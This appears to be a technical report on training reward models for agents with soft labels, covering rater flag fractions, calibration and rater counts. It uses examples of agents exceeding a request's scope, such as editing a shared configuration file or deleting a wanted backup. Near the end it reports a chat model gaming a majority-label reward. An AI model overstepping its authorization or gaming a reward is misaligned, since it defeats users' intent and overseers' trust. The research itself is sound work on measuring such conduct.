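A reward model that reported the true probability of a flag for every action would be calibrated to raters. Calibration requires much less, because it concerns only the average across actions that receive the same prediction. The model could predict 0.4 both for actions that 10% of raters flag and for actions that 70% flag, and it would still be calibrated if the average came to 40%.

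The Brier score can be split into parts that separate calibration from the ability to tell actions apart. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation. Take all the held-out actions with the same prediction q, and let f be the share of votes on them that are flags. The expected score for this group is

f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q² = (q − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term on the right is the group's calibration error. The second is the variance of the votes within the group. Averaged over all groups, this variance equals f̄(1 − f̄), where f̄ is the overall flag rate, minus the variance of the groups' flag rates around f̄. The result is

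Brier score = calibration error − resolution + f̄(1 − f̄)

Resolution is the variance of the groups' flag rates, and it is high when the model separates actions that many raters flag from actions that few flag. The last term is the total variance of the votes, which depends only on the actions and the raters. Resolution can bring the score below this total, but even a model that predicts every action's flag rate p exactly still scores the irreducible variance, which is the average of p(1 − p) over the actions.

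Suppose 40% of raters would flag each action in one half of a test set, and 20% would flag each action in the other half. The overall flag rate is 0.3, so the total variance is 0.21. The irreducible variance is 0.20, the average of the two halves' variances, 0.24 and 0.16. The table compares four models that have learned their targets exactly.

| Model | Predictions for the two halves | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
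|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on fractions | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Trained on majorities of five | 0.317 and 0.058 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.214 |
| Always predicts "in scope" | 0 and 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.300 |

The model trained on majorities of five separates the two halves as well as the model trained on fractions, but it is so poorly calibrated that its Brier score is worse than that of a model that predicts 0.3 for everything. The constant model is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between actions, so a developer needs to check both calibration and separation.

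Even the best model in the table scores 0.200, because raters disagree about these actions. A high Brier score may therefore mean that the model is poor or that the actions are contested. Comparing predictions with fractions instead of single votes makes it easier to tell which. For Action A, a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of 0.24 against one vote, but only 0.012 against the fraction from twenty votes.

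*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that every strictly proper score, meaning one that only the true probability minimizes, splits in a similar way. For cross-entropy, the calibration term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains. The choice of score affects which errors count most. In the example, the penalty for predicting 0.058 for an action that 20% of raters flag is larger than the penalty for predicting 0.317 for one that 40% flag, by a factor of about three under the Brier score and nearly eight under cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is therefore the stricter test of whether a model underestimates objections to actions that few people flag.

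### Scoring one action or comparing two

All of this assumes that raters judge one action at a time. Developers often train reward models on comparisons instead, where a rater picks the better of two responses. Such data is usually modeled with Bradley–Terry, which gives each response a reward r and sets the probability that a rater prefers B to A at σ(r_B − r_A), where σ is the sigmoid function.

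Comparisons can have soft labels too. If z is the share of raters who prefer B, the loss is

−z log σ(r_B − r_A) − (1 − z) log σ(r_A − r_B)

This is the same cross-entropy as before, with the difference in rewards in place of the logit. Suppose 14 of 20 raters think that Action B, which only reports the configuration problem, respects the request better than Action A. Then z is 0.7, and the loss is lowest when r_B − r_A = log(0.7/0.3), or 0.847.

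Adding 5 to both rewards would leave every predicted preference unchanged, because the model uses only the difference, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The comparisons therefore cannot show how many raters object to either action. Consider two pairs:

- An agent corrects one spelling mistake that the user did not mention, or it corrects two.
- An agent deletes one backup that the user wanted to keep, or it deletes two.

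Nearly everyone might accept both actions in the spelling pair and reject both in the backup pair. But if 70% of raters prefer the smaller action in each pair, the Bradley–Terry model learns the same difference, 0.847, for both. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* similarly criticizes the outputs of such reward models as uncalibrated relative scores.

A yes-or-no question about a single action provides the missing reference point. Each rater compares the action with their own idea of what the request allows, and a logit of 0 always means that half of raters would flag it. The flag rate is therefore absolute, at least for that pool of raters and those instructions.

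Comparisons have an advantage when raters differ in strictness. A strict rater who would flag both actions and a lenient one who would flag neither can still agree on which goes further beyond the request. Comparisons may be enough if the developer only needs to rank actions within one task. They are harder to use for setting a scope penalty to subtract from the reward for finishing the task, because the developer then needs to know whether 5% or 95% of raters would flag an action.

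### Theory and experiments on soft preferences

Most work on soft labels for reward models concerns comparisons. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) turns ratings such as "slightly better" and "same as" into numbers between 0 and 1 and uses them as z in the loss above.

Liu and colleagues' theory rests on the assumption that the average rating of a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Individual raters can be far off as long as their errors cancel out. They call this the "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. To make the assumption more plausible, they suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

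Under this assumption, coarse and fine ratings have the same expected loss because cross-entropy is linear in the label. Finer ratings help when data is limited. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on how much worse the model may do on new data than on its training data. Roughly, a coarse label is a fine label with added randomness, so training on fine labels gives the model less noise to fit.

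This result also applies to flag fractions. A vote drawn at random from a panel of twenty is the panel's fraction with extra randomness added, so for a given set of actions, the bound for fractions is at least as good as the bound for single votes. But the theorem does not quantify the benefit or hold the number of votes fixed, and twenty votes per action cost twenty times as much as one.

The theorem also does not show that fractions are better than majority verdicts, because it assumes that each binary label is a single unbiased vote. A majority verdict from five raters is biased, averaging 0.317 when the population's rate is 0.4. The argument against majority verdicts has to be based on this bias, as it is in the work of Cheng and colleagues.

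Liu and colleagues simulated the ratings. They used a large reward model to score about 77,000 response pairs, converted the score gaps into preference probabilities, and rescaled the probabilities to look more like human data. They then trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, on labels of varying fineness. The binary labels were random draws from the probabilities, so each one corresponds to a single vote. The last two columns show accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test set.

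| Training label | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from adding a single middle option. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, the differences were about half a percentage point or less, which is within the variation between runs. These results support soft labels fairly well, but the raters were simulated and unbiased by design, and real raters may be biased.

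The second experiment varied the share of tied pairs, which have a label of 0.5, while keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768. Including some ties raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 92.2% to as much as 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 95.3% for Gemma. The results on RewardBench were mixed. Both models failed when trained only on ties, which makes sense because giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly.

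Without ties, Llama's held-out loss in this experiment was 1.04 and Gemma's was 6.48, even though both ranked more than 92% of pairs correctly. A model that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69, so both models must have assigned extremely high probabilities to some wrong answers. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the losses fell to 0.33 for Llama and 0.60 for Gemma.

The way Liu and colleagues built the labels may explain this result. The large reward model's preferred response never had a probability below 0.5, so every pair that was not a tie had a label entirely in that response's favor. Without ties, the training set therefore resembled a set of majority verdicts, and nothing stopped the reward differences from growing. Each tie pulled a difference back toward zero. This is a reason to keep scope labels for actions on which raters split evenly, though a developer using majority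 verdicts might be tempted to discard them.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the numbers in this kind of soft labeling are arbitrary, because the data give no reason to set "slightly better" at 0.75 rather than 0.65. Its alternative learns the cutoffs between rating levels along with the rewards. In tests on human ratings with three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks, the version with symmetric cutoffs beat soft labels in 11 of the 12 combinations, although some margins were tiny.

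This objection does not apply to a flag fraction, because the developer gets 0.40 by counting votes. It would apply if the developer asked each rater to score appropriateness on a five-point scale and then decided that the middle score was worth 0.5. In that case, learning the cutoffs looks better. But learned cutoffs do not prevent overconfidence. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model can put every training pair at the right level, scaling up all the rewards and cutoffs together always lowers the loss, so they had to add a penalty on large cutoffs.

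## What supervised learning found about soft labels

In theory, a model trained on flag fractions learns to predict them. Researchers have tested how well this works with classifiers, which sort images, sentences or comments into categories. The results of two 2026 studies appear to conflict on how much soft labels help. Simple substitutes performed much worse than soft labels in one study, while in the other, a small correction to a model already trained on majority labels recovered most of the benefit. None of the experiments used agent actions, though a few used ratings of safety or abuse, which are closer to scope judgments than labels for photographs are.

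### Early results on images

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected about 51 judgments on each of 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as cat, dog and truck. They trained eight kinds of image classifier on the share of judgments each category received, a dataset they call CIFAR-10H, and compared them with the same kinds trained on ordinary hard labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the test set least similar to the training images. Cross-entropy improved more, falling by 29% and 38%. The models trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

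Part of this gain might come from any softening of the labels, whether or not it reflects what people saw. To test this, Peterson and colleagues gave every image in a category the same soft label. For one of their models, DenseNet, cross-entropy against human votes was 0.59 after fine-tuning on hard labels, 0.39 with category-wide soft labels and 0.32 with each image's own fractions. Single votes drawn at random did about as well (0.31), as the derivation for separate votes predicts.

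In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked each rater for probabilities instead of a single category. Classifiers trained on these labels, from about six raters per image, performed roughly as well as classifiers trained on the 51 votes per image in CIFAR-10H. But the labels took more time in total to collect, because each rater needed about 32 seconds per image instead of 1.8. Six raters therefore spent about 190 seconds on an image, compared with 92 seconds for 51 raters.

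They changed the labels of only 900 images, most of them ambiguous, and left 6,100 others with hard labels. As a control, they replaced the 900 hard labels with a uniform distribution, which carries no information about the image. This lowered cross-entropy from 2.03 to 1.60, while the CIFAR-10H fractions lowered it to 1.33. About 60% of the improvement therefore came from removing a confident label, and the other 40% from the information in the raters' labels.

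### Soft labels and corrected labels

Collecting more votes can also correct a wrong label. If the original label for an image is "7" and most new raters see a "1", a model trained on the new fractions may improve just because the most popular answer has changed. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated this effect from the effect of training on fractions.

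In one study, 480 people re-labeled about 5,500 images of digits, with an average of six raters per image. For each digit from 0 to 9, the rater answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". Some images were handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The others came from a program that blends two digits into one ambiguous shape, and their original labels were generated by another model. The raters' majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the handwritten images and 33% of the generated ones.

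Pavlovic and colleagues then trained each of three small neural networks separately on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. Comparing the first two shows the effect of correcting labels, and comparing the last two shows the effect of keeping the fractions. The table's accuracy columns give the range across the three networks in percentage points. The last two columns give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the raters' distribution and the predictions of LeNet, the most accurate network. Lower divergence is better.

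| Images | Accuracy gain from corrected labels | Further gain from soft labels | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, raters disagreed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Handwritten, raters unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Generated, raters disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Generated, raters unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

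Correcting labels explains most of the accuracy gain on generated images that raters labeled unanimously, many of which originally had the wrong label. On the other images, soft labels contributed at least as much as the corrections, although some of the gains on handwritten digits are small compared with the variation between training runs. Soft labels improved the predicted probabilities more than the accuracy. They cut LeNet's divergence by about half or more on images that divided the raters, but made almost no difference on unanimous images.

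The generated images also came with soft labels from a model, which did worse than hard majority labels from people. On the disputed images, LeNet's divergence was 1.61 after training on the model's soft labels, compared with 0.91 after training on the hard labels. A developer who wants to save money by having a language model estimate flag fractions would need to check the estimates against human votes first, although a current language model may well do better than this digit generator.

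These networks were deliberately small so that they could not memorize the training set. Hard labels may do more damage to a large reward model, which can memorize its training data.

### Calibration error against the majority

Many of these studies also report expected calibration error, the usual measure of whether a classifier is overconfident. It groups predictions by the probability the model gives its top answer, then compares that probability with how often the answer is correct. If the model is right on 90% of the items where it gives its top answer a 90% probability, the gap for that group is zero. The score is the average gap across groups, weighted by group size.

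The calibration measure requires a correct answer for every item, and researchers usually use the majority verdict. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed why this fails on disputed items. They imagined an oracle that reports the exact share of raters behind each answer. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. Its average confidence is lower because raters disagree, so it scores as underconfident.

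For example, suppose 40% of raters flag each of many actions like Action A, the repair that also edits a shared configuration file, and a reward model correctly predicts a flag fraction of 0.4. The model is then 60% confident that each action is in scope. If a large panel judges each action, nearly every majority verdict is "in scope", so the calibration error is close to 0.40. The model could bring its error to zero only by predicting that nobody objects.

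The penalty grows with the number of raters on the panel. A majority vote of five raters would call these actions in scope 68% of the time, for an error of 0.08, and a majority vote of 21 would do so 83% of the time, for an error of 0.23. Adding raters to the test set would therefore give the same well-calibrated model a worse score.

Baan and colleagues measured this on ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table compares RoBERTa, a standard language classifier, with the oracle. The last column shows the average distance between the predicted distribution and the raters' distribution. For a yes-or-no flag, this distance is the gap between the predicted and actual fractions of raters who flag the action.

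| Model | Calibration error against the majority | Distance from the raters' distribution |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 0.25 | 0 |

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one number, the temperature, which the developer chooses using held-out data. It nearly eliminated RoBERTa's calibration error against the majority label but barely moved the model's predictions toward the raters' distribution. Scaling reduced the number of very bad predictions, but also the number of nearly perfect ones.

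*Express Your Doubts* (2025) criticizes Baan and colleagues for defining calibration as a match with the share of annotators who choose a label. If raters make independent random mistakes about a question that has a right answer, a 60% majority among many raters is correct far more than 60% of the time. The criticism is fair for questions of fact, and it matches the earlier distinction between the flag fraction and the probability that an action was unauthorized. A developer who wants to predict objections should still compare the model's predictions with the flag fraction.

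### Label smoothing as a free substitute

Label smoothing softens hard labels without extra votes. With K possible answers and a strength α, the majority's answer gets 1 − α + α/K and every other answer gets α/K. For a scope flag with α = 0.2, each "in scope" label becomes 0.1 and each "out of scope" label becomes 0.9. 40% of raters flag Action A and 5% flag Action B, which only reports the configuration problem, but both actions get 0.1.

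*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared hard labels, soft labels from all 100 raters, and five strengths of label smoothing. Kohli fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language classifier with 86 million parameters, on 2,179 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, with five training runs for each setting.

One of his measures is how well the model identifies the items that divide people. Kohli calculated the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and that of the raters' votes. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when the votes are evenly split. For a scope flag it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), or 0.97 for Action A and 0.29 for Action B. Entropy does not show which side is ahead, since it is the same for flag fractions of 0.4 and 0.6. But among actions that most raters accept, which all get the same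 majority label, ranking by entropy is the same as ranking by flag fraction.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error against the majority | KL from raters' distribution | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Hard labels, then temperature scaling | 76.9% | 0.038 | 0.212 | 0.491 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | 76.5% | 0.047 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
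| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 76.4% | 0.077 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Soft labels | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing brought predictions closer to the raters' distribution, but at every strength the entropy correlation stayed at or below 0.489, compared with 0.487 for hard labels and 0.643 for soft labels. Accuracy barely differed between the methods. Hard labels had the lowest calibration error against the majority label, for the reason Baan and colleagues gave.

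Kohli also divided the test items into thirds by how much raters disagreed. Smoothing with α = 0.3 gave a KL divergence of 0.177 in all three groups, while soft labels gave 0.121, 0.121 and 0.167, from the clearest third to the most disputed. Only the strongest smoothing beat soft labels on the most disputed third (0.143), but its divergence on the clearest third was 0.265, more than double that of soft labels. A developer who smooths scope labels faces the same trade-off, because enough smoothing to represent Action A properly would make ordinary actions look contested.

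Splitting the Brier score into calibration error and resolution leads to the same conclusion. Moderate smoothing cut calibration error from 0.033 to 0.012 but barely changed resolution, which went from 0.160 to 0.161. Soft labels improved both, cutting calibration error to 0.005 and raising resolution to 0.171.

Soft-label models train on the same kind of data that Kohli uses to test them, so he repeated the comparison using labels from 80 raters for training and from the other 20 for testing. The entropy correlation was 0.577 with soft labels and at most 0.417 with smoothing. The gap was wider in a larger model, RoBERTa-large, where the correlation was 0.615 with soft labels and at most 0.366 with smoothing.

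The size of the benefit also depends on how much of the model is trained. Singh and colleagues used ChaosNLI too, but trained only a small classifier on top of fixed text representations. Soft labels raised their entropy correlation from 0.130 to 0.284. Across their three datasets, soft labels reduced KL divergence by 32% on average, and accuracy was the same or better.

### How many raters are needed

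Kohli trained on random subsets of the 100 votes per item to find out how much of the benefit remains with fewer raters. He then repeated the experiment on DICES-990, a larger companion to the DICES safety dataset described earlier. At least 58 raters judged each of its 990 chatbot conversations safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of the full improvement over hard labels achieved with each number of raters.

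| Raters per item | ChaosNLI, KL divergence | ChaosNLI, entropy correlation | DICES-990, KL divergence | DICES-990, entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Three raters are enough for most of the gain in matching the distribution of answers, but only about half of the gain in ranking items by how contested they are. Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares. On ChaosNLI, the entropy of three votes correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.85 for twenty votes.

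DICES-990 is the closest of these datasets to scope labels, because its raters give yes-or-no judgments about how an AI system behaved. Kohli calls this replication exploratory. It differs from the first experiment in its task, its numbers of answers, raters and items, its lack of task-specific pretraining, and the balance of its labels (the majority verdict was "unsafe" for 83.5% of conversations). Any of these differences could affect how quickly the gains level off. He also did not test label smoothing on DICES-990, so the advantage of soft labels over smoothing remains untested on safety judgments.

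Twenty raters per action looks like a reasonable target for a developer who needs to rank contested actions, and ten or fewer may be enough to get the overall level right. These numbers are uncertain because Kohli always used all 100 votes on the validation items used to decide when to stop training, so a developer with only three votes per item might do worse. He also kept the number of items fixed, so his results do not show whether twenty votes on each of 1,000 actions are better than five votes on each of 4,000.

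Some methods for cleaning up labels would undo the benefit of collecting these votes. The Dawid–Skene method, a standard way to combine raters' labels, assumes that every item has one true answer and estimates how reliable each rater is. When Kohli applied it to DICES-990, it assigned labels with more than 99% confidence to 92% of conversations, treating most of the disagreement as error. A developer who wants flag fractions should keep the raw counts or find another way to remove careless raters.

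### Calibrating a finished model

In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model needs soft labels during training. They used 9,553 Instagram comments that most raters considered cyberbullying. Five raters had judged each comment, and the models predicted how the raters divided between mild, moderate and severe. The raters were unanimous on the severity of only 4.1% of comments.

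Researchers trained two versions of the same DeBERTa model, one on majority labels and one on the fraction of raters who chose each label. They then adjusted the majority-trained version in steps and compared its predictions with the raters' distribution. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three severity levels.

| Step | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
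| Majority-trained model, unadjusted | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Larger adjustment, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Larger adjustment, fitted to the raters' fractions | 0.144 | 67% |
| The same adjustment on a model trained on fractions | 0.137 | 70% |
| Noise floor | 0.069 | 100% |

The noise floor is the score of a model that predicts exactly how the whole population of raters would split. It cannot be zero because five votes are only a sample of that population. The real limit for a model given only the text is probably higher.

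The larger adjustment has 12 parameters. It takes the logarithms of the three predicted probabilities, multiplies them by a 3 × 3 matrix, adds a constant for each level and converts the result back into probabilities. With so few parameters, the fit needs little data per comment. Fitting to one label per comment gave a Brier score of 0.146, the same as fitting to all five in that comparison.

Training on fractions still helped by 0.007 after calibration, and the advantage appeared with all five random seeds. But soft labels did not make calibration unnecessary, because without it the model trained on fractions scored 0.155, worse than the calibrated model trained on majority labels.

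Bisharat and colleagues repeated the steps on EPIC, a dataset of yes-or-no judgments about irony, and ConvAbuse, which grades abuse on five levels. Temperature scaling achieved 63% of the possible improvement on EPIC and 27% on ConvAbuse. The larger adjustment added nothing on EPIC and did slightly worse on ConvAbuse. Training on fractions brought the totals to 67% and 32%. In all three datasets, calibration achieved most of the improvement that any method did, although no method achieved more than about a third of the possible improvement on ConvAbuse.

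EPIC also includes the raters' gender. Men and women reached different majority verdicts on 26% of its items, and a single predicted fraction cannot show which group objects. Training on fractions improved the match with both groups' votes, but the model still predicted men's votes better than women's by the same margin as before.

### Whether calibration can replace soft labels

Kohli found that temperature scaling did almost nothing for a majority-trained DeBERTa model, while Bisharat and colleagues, also using DeBERTa, found that it achieved half of the possible improvement. One reason for the difference is how overconfident the models were before scaling. Kohli kept the version of each model that did best on validation data, and his majority-trained model already had a calibration error of only 0.036 against the majority labels. Its best temperature was about 1.05, which is almost no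 change. Bisharat and colleagues trained for a fixed eight passes through the data, and their unscaled model was far too confident even about majority labels.

The two studies agree better when they measure the same thing. Kohli also applied temperature scaling to his label-smoothing models, this time fitting it to the raters' fractions. The best of these models had a KL divergence of 0.161, compared with 0.226 for unadjusted hard labels and 0.127 for soft labels with the same scaling. The two simple methods together therefore achieved about two thirds of the reduction in KL divergence that scaled soft labels did. But their entropy correlation was only 0.494, compared with 0.654 for soft labels.

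A model can match the vote distribution fairly well without knowing which items are contested. Bisharat and colleagues tested a lookup table that maps each level predicted by the majority-trained model to the average vote distribution for comments with that prediction. It scored 0.154, close to the full adjustment's 0.144, so most of the drop from 0.294 requires knowing only a comment's predicted level. A lookup table for scope labels would give the same flag fraction to every action predicted to be in scope. It might get the average penalty right, but it would penalize Action A and Action B equally.

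Calibration has a similar limit when there are only two answers. Temperature scaling turns a predicted flag fraction σ(s) into σ(s/T). With a temperature of 2, predictions of 0.01 and 0.10 become about 0.09 and 0.25. The actions stay in the same order at any temperature, so temperature scaling can't correct a majority-trained model that ranks two actions wrongly.

But soft labels did not improve the ranking on the Instagram comments either. The rank correlation between model confidence and rater disagreement was weak for both kinds of training, at about 0.12 in absolute value. Calibrating the model trained on fractions raised it only to 0.14. Five votes give a noisy estimate of disagreement, which lowers any correlation, but probably not enough to explain values this low. It may be hard to predict from a comment's text whether people will disagree on its severity. In that case, the model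 had little to learn from soft labels, which is partly why calibration looked like a good substitute.

Panel size may also matter, though neither study tested this. As calculated earlier, a reward model trained on the majority votes of five raters predicts 0.058 and 0.317 for actions whose true flag rates are 0.20 and 0.40. Dividing its logits by a single temperature of 1.9 corrects both predictions almost completely, to 0.19 and 0.40. The developer has to fit that temperature to individual votes, because the model is already calibrated to the majority verdicts.

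Calibration stops working with panels of 100, as in ChaosNLI, because a majority of so large a panel will accept nearly every action that 40% of people or fewer would flag. Majority labels from small panels are less reliable, but calibration can recover more information from them about the share of people who would flag an action.

For scope labels, the choice depends on which votes the developer has. If individual votes exist for the whole training set, training on them requires nothing extra, and calibrating the model afterwards is still worthwhile. If the developer has only majority verdicts for most actions, a sensible compromise is to collect new votes on a smaller set and calibrate to those. This should correct the average level of the predictions, but only a test on actions with many votes each would show whether the model can also distinguish mildly contested actions from heavily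 contested ones.

### Underconfidence on unanimous items

Bisharat and colleagues found that their models did worst on the comments where all five raters agreed. Brier scores there were 0.32 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for comments where the raters split three to two. A model would score 0.32 if it gave the unanimous answer a probability of 0.6 and a neighboring level 0.4. They explain that a model trained on soft labels rarely gives any answer a probability near 1, even when the raters all agreed.

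Soft labels are probably not the whole cause, because the majority-trained version did worse than the soft-label version on every pattern of votes, including unanimous ones. Raters were unanimous on only one comment in 25, and the models apparently could not identify which ones, so it was reasonable for them to avoid extreme predictions on all comments. Some of the measured error also comes from the small panels. If 80% of people would call a comment severe, all five raters on a panel will do so 33% of the time, and a model that correctly predicts 0.8 will look underconfident in those cases.

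Pavlovic and colleagues' results on handwritten digits show that the problem is avoidable. Raters agreed unanimously on about 60% of the images, and models trained on soft labels predicted those images as well as models trained on majority labels did. A clear "3" looks different from an ambiguous one, so a model can learn when to make a confident prediction.

Scope labels may be closer to the digits than to the comments, since most tool calls in ordinary work are routine and nearly everyone would accept them. Flagrant violations are a greater concern because they are rare. If a training set contains many contested edits and few destructive deletions, the reward model might predict 0.6 for a deletion that every rater would flag. An average score over all actions could hide this error, so a developer should check the predictions for unanimously flagged actions separately.

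## Reward models and judges trained on divided votes

Researchers have also trained reward models and automated judges (language models prompted to grade outputs) on divided votes. Either can supply an agent's reward, but almost all of the votes were about chat responses rather than agents' actions.

### Confident rewards for split votes

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people compared each pair of chat responses. On 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. Mistakes explained a minority of these splits. In about a fifth of the splits, the request was underspecified and each response answered a different reasonable reading of it. These cases are the closest match to a dispute about scope.

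They trained one version of a Bradley–Terry reward model on the majority labels for these comparisons and another on every individual vote. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
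| Raters split | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |

The models trained on majority votes were about as confident on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Training on every vote lowered confidence by nearly the same amount on both kinds of pair.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models to predict a mean reward and a variance for each response, treating people's opinions of it as a bell curve. Training fits these predictions to the raters' answers ("significantly better", "slightly better" or "tied"). They tested whether each model could pick out the split pairs, using AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The single-reward models trained on every vote scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. The models with a variance scored 0.615 and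 0.582, and predicted preferences about as accurately as before. A model that predicted the whole distribution of 1-to-5 ratings scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

These models seem to have learned how much people disagree on average but not which pairs they disagree on, although a model trained on every vote should in theory learn each pair's vote share. The same thing happened with the severity of Instagram comments, and it could happen to a model trained on flag fractions. Even 0.648 is a modest score.

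Prompted judges had the same problem. One judge named a winner in 73.8% of the split MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. On underspecified requests, the judges also scored responses that asked the user for clarification lower than responses that covered several interpretations, with averages of 6.94 and 8.48 out of 10. If a judge with this bias supplied an agent's reward, the agent would get a lower reward for asking first. These results date from 2024, so current judges may behave differently.

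*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) keeps yes-or-no labels but trains the model to leave a larger gap between the chosen and rejected answers' rewards when voters agree more. The loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), where the margin m is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The votes were ten samples per pair from Llama 3 70B. On test pairs with more than one good answer, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's estimates of how others would vote rose from 0.572 to 0.626. Even when m is 0, this loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards grows, so it does not train the model to match the vote share.

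Another option is to remove split votes from the training data, but this can make the reward model less accurate. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons. The set with the least agreement produced the worst model, but a set with the natural spread of agreement produced a better model than the set with the most agreement.

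Some methods keep the split items but treat the disagreement as error. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same single-label data and turned their average score gap for each pair into a soft label. For about a quarter of the pairs, the ten models on average favored the response that the human had rejected, so the new label did too. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes, like the Dawid–Skene method, that each pair has one true preference. Either method would suit votes cast in haste, but applied to scope, it could also override the votes of raters who sincerely hold a stricter standard than most.

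### Vote shares against majority labels

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained Bradley–Terry models on vote shares and on majority labels from the same datasets, then scored them on the public benchmarks RewardBench and PPE-P.

For a model with 3 billion parameters, training on vote shares usually gave better probabilities than training on majority labels. On RewardBench, vote shares gave a lower (better) Brier score with HelpSteer3 as the training data (0.169 against 0.178) and with PersonalLLM (0.209 against 0.245), but a higher one with MultiPref (0.209 against 0.194). On PPE-P, vote shares gave a lower score with both MultiPref (0.236 against 0.295) and HelpSteer3 (0.267 against 0.285). However, only one of those four PPE-P scores is better than 0.25, the score of a model that always predicts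 0.5. The benchmarks also have only one preferred response per pair, so they do not test whether a prediction matches the vote on a disputed pair.

Fang and colleagues then used the reward models trained on MultiPref to pick the highest-scoring of several generated responses. Models trained on vote shares and models trained on majority labels did about equally well. When they trained a small chat model by reinforcement learning, the majority-label reward soon led to worse responses, because the chat model learned to score well without answering well. They do not report this rapid decline for the plain reward model trained on vote shares.

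This is the best available evidence that vote shares still help once a policy trains against the reward, but it is limited. It covers one training dataset and one policy with 1 billion parameters, and another reward model, rather than people, judged the quality of the responses. A reward model that also predicted a variance declined quickly too, and it was apparently also trained on vote shares.

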